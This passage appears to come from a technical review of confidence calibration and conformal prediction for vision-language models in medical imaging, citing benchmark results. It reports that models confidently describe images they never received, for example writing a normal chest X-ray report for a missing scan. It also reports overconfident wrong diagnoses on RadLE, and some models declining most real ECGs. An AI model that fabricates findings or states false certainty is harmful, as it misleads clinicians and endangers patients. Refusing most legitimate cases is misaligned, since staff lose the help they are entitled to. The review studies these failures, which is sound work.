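Muhamath (2026), in *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, used five steps to hide the part of the image that the question was about. Over 176 such sequences, the confidence of a small Qwen model moved in the wrong direction 43.6% of the time. Random movement would have given about 50%.

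Muhamath then trained a small add-on model to predict whether each answer was right. Also training it to lower its confidence as more of the evidence disappeared reduced the violations from 33.0% to 30.3% but didn't clearly improve AUROC. The original model's confidence had more violations but was still better for deciding which answers to accept. A hospital therefore has to test both properties, because a score that responds better to missing evidence isn't necessarily better for finding errors.

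### Stated and internal confidence in poor light

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares a model's stated confidence with its average token probability, here called internal confidence. The test used 100 photographs of food, with four possible answers each, and six kinds of image damage at three strengths. The table gives results for Qwen2-VL 2B.

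| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Medium low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition, so it was almost useless as a warning. Internal confidence was a much better warning until the pictures became very dark. Accuracy then fell by 77 percentage points, while stated confidence fell by about three and internal confidence by about six. A second small model, SmolVLM, failed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.54.

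The AUROC of 0.92 on undamaged photographs is based on only one wrong answer. Its published 95% interval, 0.86 to 0.97, is too narrow because the bootstrap can only resample that one error. The results for medium low light and severe blur are better evidence because they include eight and seven errors, respectively. In both conditions, the intervals for stated and internal confidence don't overlap.

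Ferdous also tried to correct the stated confidence by temperature scaling, which rescales all confidences with one number fitted on undamaged photographs. This reduced ECE in most conditions but raised it from 0.65 to 0.76 in severe low light. No rescaling can help much when a model gives nearly the same confidence to every answer. Ferdous instead recommends checking image quality before giving the image to the model. For a hospital, this would mean rejecting a very dark scan before the model runs, rather than relying on the model to report low confidence.

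### Adding noise to reveal ambiguity

Changing the image can also be part of computing an uncertainty score. Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats every time it sees the same image. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, examined Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers to questions about misleading images. Semantic entropy was low on the images for which the model's internal representation was most definite, but it rose when the researchers added slight noise to the images.

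Their score uses this effect:

1. Make ten copies of the image, each with different slight noise, and keep the question fixed.
2. Ask the model for an answer to each copy.
3. Group the answers by meaning and choose one answer to represent each group.
4. For every ordered pair of groups, multiply their shares of the answers by the distance in meaning between their representatives, and add up the results.

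If a model answers "pneumonia" for six copies of a scan and "fluid" for four, and the distance between the two answers is 0.8, the score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.38. If the model answers "pneumonia" for all ten, the score is zero.

| Questions | Model | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Visual semantic entropy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (A-OKVQA) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.702 | 0.783 |
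| General knowledge (A-OKVQA) | Gemma 3 4B | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| Misleading images (VILP) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| Misleading images (VILP) | Gemma 3 4B | 0.660 | 0.665 |

Huy and colleagues don't reword the question, because rewording affects the answers more than slight image noise does. When they varied both for Qwen2.5-VL, on average 54% of the answers in a group came from the same wording of the question, and 39% came from the same noisy image. A score based on both kinds of change would therefore mostly measure sensitivity to wording.

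It is less clear that the new score measures ambiguity in the relevant part of the image. On A-OKVQA, adding noise only to the objects mentioned in the question or answer gave an AUROC of 0.79, and adding it everywhere else gave 0.75. Grouping answers the same way without noise gave 0.71, so noise outside the relevant objects produced about half of the improvement. Part of the score seems to reflect how easily any disturbance changes the answer, which may be useful to a hospital but isn't the same as ambiguity in the scan.

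### Missing images

The most extreme change is to remove the image altogether. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested described the missing images, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described the missing images this way at least 90% of the time. GPT-5 wrote a normal report on a chest X-ray that didn't exist, and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a nonexistent brain scan. If an upload failed, a hospital could receive a complete report on a scan the model never received.

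A language model judged whether each reply expressed doubt based only on its wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether token probabilities or semantic entropy would have given a warning. The models' inventions often differed from one run to the next, so sampling several answers might have exposed some of them.

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six established benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. A small text-only model, trained on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, outscored the leading multimodal models on that benchmark's unseen questions.

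This creates a problem for confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose a benchmark has 60 questions that a model can mostly answer from the text and 40 that require the image. The model reports 95% confidence on each of the first 60 and gets 57 right. It reports 50% confidence on each of the other 40 and gets 20 right.

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from the text | 95% | 95% | 0.50 |
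| Requiring the image | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| All 100 | 77% | 77% on average | 0.80 |

The ECE is zero and the overall AUROC looks good, but the confidence shows only which questions are easy to guess. It would not help a hospital whose questions all require the scan. Evaluators can check a published AUROC for this problem by calculating it separately for questions that models still answer correctly without the image.

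Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. On three benchmarks, this removed about three quarters of the questions. The ranking of three models changed on two of the benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapping places each time. Their scores on the remaining questions differed by only about five questions out of 428 on one benchmark and ten out of 514 on the other, so the new order could be due to chance.

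The filter also removes good questions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time, even when the question requires the image. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 was right only 15% of the time with the image, less than the 20% expected from guessing. The filter seems to have left questions whose text points towards a wrong answer.

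A model that always declines can also score well on a test with missing images. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares real mammograms with unrelated, blank and missing images, for which "none of the above" is the right answer. A Qwen model chose that option almost regardless of the image. Its average confidence in the right answer was 75% to 100% on the useless inputs but only 2.9% on the real mammograms. None of the tested models' confidence followed the evidence.

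Calibration can depend on the form of the evidence as well as its content. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), replacing images with detailed written descriptions raised ECE from 0.088 to 0.254. Generating new images from the same descriptions partly restored calibration. A generated image can't contain more information about the original than the description did, so lost detail can't fully explain the higher ECE.

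### Telling the model that it may decline

Wang and Nalisnick (2025) had more success with a simple instruction in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, an early version of *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*. They asked models to sort photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, and accuracy fell as they added more noise to the images. When the prompt also told the models to return "unknown" for ambiguous images, the models declined to classify more of the noisy photographs. Their accuracy on the rest was much higher, and nearly perfect in several settings.

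The researchers also mixed in photographs that belonged to none of the ten categories. In a medical version, the models had to classify electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, as normal or abnormal and decline pictures of random lines. The shares of valid images that the models declined can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Photographs outside the categories, declined | Valid photographs, declined | Random lines, declined | Real ECGs, declined |
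|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 2% | 100% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99% | 2% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2 7B | 76% | 2% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72% | 0.4% | 31% | 7% |

The two models that did best on everyday photographs declined to answer for most of the real ECGs. Declining may have been the right choice if they couldn't read ECGs, but it would leave the hospital's staff with nearly all the work. In the experiments by Fazla and colleagues, by contrast, models rarely chose "none of the options" when they should have. Success on everyday photographs therefore doesn't show whether a model will decline too often or too rarely on medical images.

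The instruction letting models decline to answer also helped only slightly on photographs of galaxies. Volunteers had classified the galaxies by shape, and how much they disagreed measured how ambiguous each one was. The models were less accurate on the more ambiguous galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models lacked the knowledge of galaxies needed to recognise an ambiguous one.

One proposed check is meant to predict this failure without labelled answers. The model describes each image 20 times, and the user measures how much the descriptions differ. For everyday photographs, the descriptions became more varied as the noise increased, and the models declined the images with the most varied descriptions. For galaxy images, the variety stayed the same however much the volunteers disagreed. A hospital could run this check on clear and blurred scans before relying on an instruction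 telling the model to decline.

### How artificial damage differs from real damage

Damaging images artificially makes it easy to identify what changes a model's answers. If two copies of an image differ only in blur, blur must explain any systematic difference in the answers. In a hospital, blurred scans differ from clear ones in other ways too. Very ill patients may struggle to keep still, so their scans may be more blurred and more likely to show disease. An uncertainty score that works well on randomly blurred images may still fail on these patients.

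Results also depend on how strongly the experimenter chooses to damage the image. Wang and colleagues used a slider to find settings for VLM-UQBench that made the damage visible but left the main object recognisable to people. Stronger damage can make a model refuse to answer, and weaker damage may have no effect. Their results therefore apply to a middle range of damage, which may exclude a hospital's worst scans. Ferdous found that internal confidence worked well in medium low light but failed in severe low light.

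Ferdous darkened the photographs with software, whereas a real camera in dim light would adjust its exposure and might blur the picture. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) instead studies confidence and abstention along a physical scale of visibility. For scans, a hospital could collect real images that radiologists rejected as too poor to read and pair them with repeat scans of the same patients. The damage would be real, though the pairs would match less exactly than artificial ones because the patient's position may have changed.

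Failing an artificial test is more informative than passing one. If an uncertainty score doesn't respond when someone removes the image or darkens it almost completely, a hospital has little reason to trust it to detect subtler problems. A score that responds to added noise may be sensitive only to noise, and it could still miss a scan that cuts off the base of the lung.

The experiments also don't show how often each problem occurs. If 1% of uploads fail and the model invents a report for 60% of them, six in every 1,000 reports will describe a scan that the model never received. The hospital can estimate the upload failure rate from its own records and prevent these errors with a software check that each request contains an image.

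## Audits under changed data and changed model settings

A hospital's scans next year may differ from the ones it used for testing, and a software check that catches missing images can't prevent this. Conformal prediction is useful for studying such differences because its guarantee depends on one explicit assumption, exchangeability, which means that every order in which the cases could arrive is equally likely.

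With 500 labelled scans and a 90% target, the basic conformal procedure uses the 451st smallest score as its threshold. If a new scan is exchangeable with those 500, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 501 ranks among them, so it has at least a 451/501 chance, just over 90%, of falling at or below the threshold.

A new scanner can violate the assumption. If its images are noisier and the model gives the right diagnosis lower probabilities, the new scores will tend to rank near the top, and more than 10% of them will exceed the old threshold. Set coverage, which is the share of new scores at or below that threshold, then falls below 90%. If the new scans are easier, coverage can rise above 90%.

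### Coverage within a class

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only an average:

average set coverage = Σ (share of cases in class k) × (set coverage in class k).

Suppose half of a hospital's scans show pneumonia, 40% show fluid and 10% show a collapsed lung. If the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the first two groups and 45% of the third, average coverage is 90%, yet the sets omit the right diagnosis for 55% of the collapsed lungs. Average coverage can also hide low coverage for a group of patients, such as children.

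Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, found such a gap in skin images. They chose thresholds on one public collection, HAM10000, and tested them on another, ISIC 2019. With the medical model BiomedCLIP and a method that adapts the threshold to each image, average set coverage was 0.964, but coverage for actinic keratosis, a precancerous growth, was only 0.770.

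### CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP on unfamiliar images

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) is the widest audit of this problem. Sharma and Dutta tested three vision-language models that classify an image by comparing it with a short written description of each class. They set thresholds for a 90% target on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, then applied them unchanged to other images. Their main scoring function was adaptive prediction sets, which Azad and colleagues also used.

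| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.877 |
| Sketches | 0.861 | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| Renditions, such as paintings | 0.901 | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially filtered photographs | 0.817 | 0.649 | 0.739 |
| Severe noise, blur or compression | 0.866 | 0.756 | 0.700 |

The models' ranking by average coverage depends on the type of shift. SigLIP has the highest coverage on renditions and the lowest under severe corruption, while CLIP has the highest on adversarially filtered photographs, which were hard for earlier classifiers. Sharma and Dutta describe OpenCLIP as the most robust model on renditions, but it has the lowest coverage there in their published results.

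Average set size ranks the same models much more consistently. SigLIP had the smallest sets and CLIP the largest on the original photographs, the new photographs and the sketches. On renditions, SigLIP and OpenCLIP tied for the smallest sets, and CLIP again had the largest. Consistency is therefore a reason to prefer set size, but the ranking does not show what happened to individual classes.

A class with only 50 test images can have low measured coverage by bad luck. To allow for this, Sharma and Dutta simulated a predictor that works equally well for every class:

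1. Assume a true coverage of 0.90 for every class, and draw at random how many of its images the sets would cover.
2. Record the lowest coverage of any class.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and find the value below which the lowest class fell in only 2.5% of the runs.

For the sketches, this floor is about 0.70. A class with a true coverage of 0.90 has about a 1 in 57,000 chance of falling below it. For each of the three models, 10% to 12% of the 1,000 classes fell below it, and the worst class had a coverage of zero. On renditions, the share was 1% to 7%.

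The 90% target itself would have been a poor cutoff, because 41% to 44% of the classes fell below it on sketches and about 38% would have done so by chance alone.

The simulation assumes equal coverage in every class, which the basic procedure does not guarantee. On held-out ImageNet photographs, coverage for the worst class was already only about 0.20, so the sketches widened an existing gap between classes. Average coverage can hide such a gap. On blurred photographs of cars, CLIP's average coverage stayed between 0.90 and 0.91 at four of five blur levels, while coverage for its worst class was between 0.09 and 0.20.

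The largest version of CLIP classified 61% of the sketches correctly, compared with 48% for the smallest, but 11% of its classes were still below the floor. In a comparison of six models with different training data, DFN had the smallest sets and would rank first on that metric, but it also left the largest share of classes below the floor, 14.5%. Its average coverage was the lowest of the six, so its sets were small partly because they left out the right class more often.

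### Which classes fail

Coverage fell mainly where accuracy did. Across sketch classes, the correlation between coverage and accuracy was 0.68 to 0.72, depending on the model. The prediction set contained the right class 97% to 99% of the time when the model's first choice was right, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. Classes that a model usually gets wrong therefore have low coverage, while easy classes keep the average up.

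Results on the original photographs barely predicted which classes would fail on sketches. Sharma and Dutta compared each class's coverage, accuracy, confidence and probability of the right answer on the photographs with its coverage on sketches, and found correlations between 0.06 and 0.19. A hospital could therefore test every diagnosis thoroughly on its old scanner and still not know which diagnoses a new scanner will affect.

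Combining the old measurements might work better, since Sharma and Dutta tested them one at a time. But Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that old labels and new unlabelled images are not enough in general. Suppose many scans at a new site show a faint shadow, and the model gives these scans a low probability of pneumonia. The patients might have pneumonia or something else. The images would be the same either way, so collecting more of them can't show which is true. A rule that has to cover pneumonia in both cases must include it in many prediction sets, even though it isn't needed there if the patients have something else.

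The proof allows for any kind of shift, so its conclusion may not apply when a hospital knows more about what changed. If only the prevalence of each disease has changed, and the model's outputs for each disease are distributed as before, separate thresholds for each diagnosis remain valid. If only the mix of images has changed, and a given image still implies the same chance of each disease, the hospital can give more weight to old scans that resemble the new ones. The hospital can't check either assumption from unlabelled scans alone.

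### Repairs and the price of labels

Sharma and Dutta tried several repairs on the sketches. The table gives the results for CLIP.

| Method | Information about the sketches | Average coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard threshold | None | 0.862 | 0.00 | 26.7 |
| Separate threshold for each class | None | 0.873 | 0.00 | 45.3 |
| Shared thresholds for similar classes | None | 0.830 | 0.00 | 29.6 |
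| Conf-OT, which realigns old and new scores | Unlabelled sketches | 0.898 | 0.00 | 27.9 |
| Separate threshold for each class | Labelled sketches | 0.911 | 0.75 | 39.2 |

Conf-OT brought average coverage almost back to the target and roughly halved the average shortfall per class, but the worst class still had no coverage. Treating the model's own first choices as labels made matters worse, with 36% to 57% of classes below the floor, because those choices are wrong for the classes with poor coverage. Raising the target from 90% to 99.9% increased the worst class's coverage only to 0.31, with prediction sets that averaged 453 of the 1,000 classes.

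Only labelled sketches substantially improved coverage for the worst class, which reached 0.75. Sharma and Dutta consider this still too low, but that may be too harsh. Even if every class had a true coverage of 0.90, the lowest measured coverage among 1,000 classes with 50 images each would typically be about 0.74.

Calibrating 1,000 classes separately takes many labels. At a 90% coverage target, a class needs at least nine labelled cases before the conformal procedure gives a finite threshold. With fewer, the procedure includes that class in every prediction set. With 15 labels per class (15,000 in total), coverage for the worst class was only 50% to 55%.

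A hospital that distinguishes four diagnoses needs far fewer labels. Han and colleagues give a stricter procedure, which ensures with a chosen confidence that the thresholds work for all K classes at once. For a miss rate α and a failure probability δ, the smallest number of labels per class that allows a finite threshold is

m ≥ ln(δ / 2K) / ln(1 − α).

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 49 labels for each of four diagnoses, or 101 for each of 1,000 classes. If one diagnosis makes up 2% of scans, the hospital has to label about 2,450 scans to find 49 examples. The threshold is then the highest of the 49 scores, so the sets may still be large. Halving the error in a threshold takes roughly four times as many labels.

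Akhtar and Tanveer propose a repair that needs no labels from the new site. It uses held-out cases from the original site to find diagnoses with low coverage, loosens their thresholds, and passes unfamiliar images to a person. It was the only method compared whose average and worst-class coverage both reached 0.95 among accepted images in all eight combinations of four models and two external collections.

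However, the sets contained an average of 6.7 of seven diagnoses in one collection and 4.99 of five in the other, too many to give a dermatologist much help. The method also abstained on 13% and 32% of the images, respectively. Its formal guarantee requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, so its coverage at these two sites doesn't guarantee the same coverage at a third.

### The same data with different model settings

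The scores can change even when the patient population stays the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) varied quantization and temperature, two settings that operators often change after testing. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature controls how strongly the model's probabilities favour the leading options.

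Suppose a model gives a scan a 60% probability of pneumonia, 30% of fluid and 10% of no finding at a temperature of 1, and the conformal set includes every option with at least 25%. The set contains pneumonia and fluid. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scan gets 78%, 20% and 2%, so the set contains only pneumonia. The model's first choice hasn't changed, but if the patient has fluid, the set no longer includes the correct answer.

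The audit covered eight small language models, four text benchmarks with fixed lists of answers, and 12 settings (three precision levels at four temperatures each). The table shows set coverage averaged over the eight models at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The target coverage was 0.90.

| Benchmark | Threshold set with the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
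|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions (choosing phone functions) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

A mismatch can also raise coverage. For Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia-14, coverage averaged 0.946 with thresholds from other settings and 0.908 with the matching threshold. Accuracy may explain the difference. When a model is correct on more than 90% of cases, the threshold falls among the probabilities of its correct answers. These probabilities are lower at high temperatures, so a threshold set at a high temperature is too loose at a low one. When a model is often wrong, the threshold depends on correct options that it ranked low, and a low temperature pushes their probabilities towards zero.

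Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either temperature or quantization can cause failures on its own. The evidence for temperature is stronger. Their quantization test ran the models at a fixed temperature but used thresholds from all four temperatures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of quantization.

The audit didn't include images, but a vision-language model that chooses from a list also turns its outputs into probabilities, which temperature and quantization can change in the same way. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) measured the effect of quantization on a vision-language model directly, using one clean and 18 damaged versions of 100 food photographs. Reducing Qwen2-VL 2B from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers lowered its accuracy only from 90.4% to 88.8%, but the AUROC of its average token probability fell from 0.95 to 0.80, so an accuracy test would have missed most of the harm.

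Ferdous also set a confidence threshold at which each model answered 90% of the clean photographs, then applied it to the damaged ones. Under severe glare, the 4-bit 2B model answered 65% of the questions and got 18% of those wrong. A 4-bit 7B model answered 44% and made no errors, but with only 44 answers, its true error rate could be as high as 6.6%.

The simplest protection is to set the threshold again whenever the settings change. If the operator can't know which settings will be in use, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calculating a threshold for every combination and using the loosest, though this protects only against the combinations included. On MMLU-Pro, the loosest threshold restored average coverage to 0.92 with sets of 7.5 options, compared with 7.1 for the threshold calculated for the settings in use. The increase was small because the setting they tested already needed a loose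 threshold, and it would be larger for settings that need a tight one.

Changing the wording of the prompt can also change a prediction set. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation by ranking options lower when their scores fluctuate. This can make sets smaller, but the coverage guarantee still assumes exchangeability. When Akhtar and Tanveer tried the method on ISIC 2019, coverage for the worst-covered class averaged 0.50 across four models.

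### Adapting to an unknown mix of patients

Repairs have a better chance when the new site is a different mix of familiar groups. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a second model to estimate the chance λ that a new case belongs to each known group. They then use the smallest threshold q for which

Σ λₖ × mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

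where nₖ is the number of labelled cases from group k and mₖ(q) is how many of them have a score of at most q.

Suppose a threshold of 0.80 covers 95% of scans from a hospital's fixed scanner and 75% of those from its portable one. If 80% of new scans come from the fixed scanner, the expected coverage is 91%, which meets a 90% target. If only 20% do, the expected coverage is 79%, and the threshold has to rise to meet the target.

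The method can estimate the mix for each case separately or for a whole batch. A batch estimate gives everyone the same threshold, so in the first situation patients scanned with the portable machine still get only 75% coverage. If the second model can distinguish the scanners with certainty, estimating case by case solves this problem by giving each group its own threshold.

The case-by-case guarantee requires estimates that are calibrated at the new site, though they need not be perfect. Among cases with an estimated 30% chance of coming from the portable scanner, 30% must come from it. The batch version needs only the average estimate to match the true mix. In both versions, cases within a group must look the same to the model at the old and new sites. A scanner that the hospital has never used belongs to no known group.

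Wang and colleagues tested image classifiers on 100 simulated mixes of 26 groups of ImageNet classes, with a coverage target of 95%. Both versions kept average coverage at the target in every mix, while the standard procedure fell short in some. Using the hardest group's threshold also met the target but gave far more coverage than necessary.

A third version works without group labels. For each new image, it keeps the 10% of labelled images that are most similar and gives the closest ones the most weight. It reached the target in most of the mixes, but there is no proof that it will do so under unknown shifts.

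Similarity is less helpful for coverage within classes. In *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2025) weighted labelled images by their similarity to the new one, using four versions of CLIP on nine datasets. The usual similarity measure didn't reliably make the prediction sets smaller and sometimes made them larger. When they adjusted it to favour the closest images more strongly, the sets shrank, for example from 18.1 to 17.4 aircraft types. But the average gap between each class's coverage and the target hardly changed, even though the labelled and new images came from the same collection.

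### What public datasets can show about one hospital

An audit on public data can disprove a general claim. Results on the sketches show that average coverage can be 0.86 while some classes have no coverage at all. They also show that several common repairs can leave those classes unprotected, so a hospital should test such a repair before relying on it.

The hospital can't use the audit to estimate how often its own sets will fail. Nobody knows whether a new scanner changes scans as much as sketching changes a photograph. People also chose the adversarially filtered photographs because classifiers got them wrong. Sharma and Dutta's confidence intervals come from splitting the same collections at random, so the intervals don't reflect differences between sites. The worst result among 1,000 classes will also usually look worse than the worst among four.

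Medical collections are closer to the hospital's situation, but results can differ from one collection to another. In Akhtar and Tanveer's tests on ISIC 2019, the method that adapts its threshold to each image fell short of 0.95 coverage for the worst diagnosis with three of four models. On PAD-UFES-20, it reached 0.95 with all four by listing nearly every diagnosis. A hospital that had seen only the second result could have missed the problem with actinic keratosis. To find out which diagnoses its own prediction sets leave out, the hospital needs to run labelled scans of each diagnosis from its own patients through the model, using the settings it will use in practice.

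## Evidence from radiology, robots and human users

A hospital can use labelled scans from its own patients to measure how often a model is wrong, but not to learn what happens when staff act on the model's confidence. Tests on hard cases assembled by experts are somewhat closer to real use. Tests of robots doing physical tasks, experiments in which people see a confidence score, and records from working systems are closer still.

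### RadLE 2.0 has three indices and three winners

The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam"), which the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released in July 2026. The lab tested 16 models on 200 cases and compared them with a panel of radiologists. The models had to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know".

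| Index | What raises it | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right diagnoses | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Confidence-weighted | Confident right diagnoses, few confident wrong ones | Claude Fable 5 |
| Handover readiness | Reliable answers, a large answered share, and passing uncertain cases to a radiologist | Muse Spark 1.1 |

The confidence-weighted index awards full points for a right answer at high confidence, deducts the same number for a wrong answer at high confidence, and gives zero for "I don't know". The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and Claude Fable 5 scored 758. Because its rewards and penalties are equal, the index can encourage overclaiming, as confidence-weighted accuracy does.

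Two models that behave very differently can both score about 760. At full confidence, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, so a model that is always fully confident needs 76 more right answers than wrong ones. One model could get 76 of the 200 cases right and decline the other 124, while another could answer every case and get 138 right and 62 wrong. A hospital could safely automate the first model's answers, but the second would misread almost a third of the scans.

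Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists but scored at least 230 points lower on the confidence-weighted index, so most of the gap must come from differences in the confidence they reported. For example, 23 wrong answers at full confidence, on cases where the radiologists wrote "I don't know", would produce a 230-point gap.

Three invented models show how one set of answers can have three winners.

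| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 110 | 80 | 10 | 30 | 42% |
| Y | 90 | 30 | 80 | 60 | 25% |
| Z | 70 | 14 | 116 | 56 | 17% |

X is the most accurate, Y has the best balance of right and wrong answers, and Z makes the fewest errors when it answers. Y scores higher than Z only if each wrong answer cancels fewer than 1.25 right ones. A hospital that lets a model report without a radiologist would surely weigh errors more heavily than that, and would choose Z or none of them. The handover index also depends on how its three parts are weighted against one another, so a hospital should look at each part separately.

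According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. Open-weight models and models with medical training attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Medical training evidently did not teach those models when to decline.

Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so the list of top scorers is already out of date. Results from the first version of the test became outdated just as quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) reported 83% accuracy for radiologists, 45% for trainees and 30% for the best model on 50 cases. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Three further runs of that model on the same questions scored between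 26 and 30 out of 50, a spread of eight percentage points.

### From hard cases to routine scans

Datta and colleagues deliberately chose cases for the first version that radiologists struggle with. Hard cases help the test distinguish between strong readers, but they can also make a model's warnings look more reliable than they would be on routine scans. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If the model is wrong on half the test cases, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. If it is wrong on only 5% of routine scans, 17% of the flagged answers are wrong, although the AUROC may be the same. Radiologists who find that five of every six warnings are false may start to skim them.

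A handover also helps only if the person who receives the case reads it well:

total error rate = answered share × error rate among accepted answers + passed share × radiologists' error rate on passed cases.

The scans that a model declines and passes to radiologists may be hard for people too. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital. On difficult X-rays, professionals' share of correct diagnoses fell to about 37%, while their confidence stayed very high. If a model answers 80% of scans with a 2% error rate, and radiologists make errors on 10% of the rest, the total error rate is 3.6%. If the radiologists are right on only 37% of the rest, the total would be 14.2%. The hospital might then need a second reader or another scan for the cases that the model declines.

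### Confidence before a robot moves

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Their confidence should predict whether the robot will complete the task. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested four such models in a simulator, with 500 trials for each combination of model and task set.

OpenVLA, one of the four, picks one token for each of seven parts of a movement, such as turning the wrist or closing the gripper. Zollo and Zemel use the average probability of the seven chosen tokens as the model's confidence. They focus mainly on its value before the first movement, when stopping is still safe. For all four models, Brier scores were better where the robot succeeded more often. ECE also tended to be lower there for OpenVLA and MolmoAct, but UniVLA and NORA showed no clear trend.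 Zollo and Zemel suggest that token probabilities may be less closely linked to success in UniVLA and NORA because these models encode movements in a more complicated way.

Because success rates affect both metrics, Zollo and Zemel compared each model with a constant baseline equal to the model's average confidence. The match between average confidence and success rate explained part but not all of the pattern.

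The first remedy is to average the model's confidence over different wordings of an instruction. A language model writes 20 versions of the instruction, such as "grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup", and the robot's model computes a confidence for each. The robot still follows the original instruction. Averaging lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in five of six settings, by up to roughly 40% for OpenVLA.

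The second remedy corrects each part of the movement separately. Opening and closing the gripper occurs in nearly every demonstration, while a large turn of the wrist may be rare, and Zollo and Zemel found that some parts were overconfident and others underconfident. They fit two numbers, α and β, for each part on labelled trials:

corrected confidence = (1/7) Σ σ(α_d × p_d + β_d),

where p_d is the probability of the token chosen for part d and σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. A single correction for the average could not raise one part's confidence while lowering another's.

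*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested how well OpenVLA's confidence separates failures from successes, using 100 simulated trials of ten tasks. The lowest confidence across the seven parts of the movement had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Training the model to be more confident in successful attempts than in failed ones raised this to 0.73. But average task success fell from 58% to 55%, possibly because the training also changed which movements the robot chose.

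A small add-on that predicted failure from the original model's internal representation reached an AUROC of 0.64 without changing the robot's behaviour. The retrained model reached 0.74 using its usual average confidence, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.20. The drop of three percentage points in task success is also too small to establish from 100 test cases. Choosing between the two methods requires measuring task success as well as AUROC, because a method that improves failure prediction may also make the robot fail more often.

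### Why one score does not fit a task that unfolds

When a model reads a scan, its answer is complete by the time the hospital sees the uncertainty score. A robot's first score comes before most of the events that will decide the outcome. At each time t, the useful quantity is

P(the task will succeed | everything observed up to time t),

and it should change as the robot gets a better view, grips an object or drops it.

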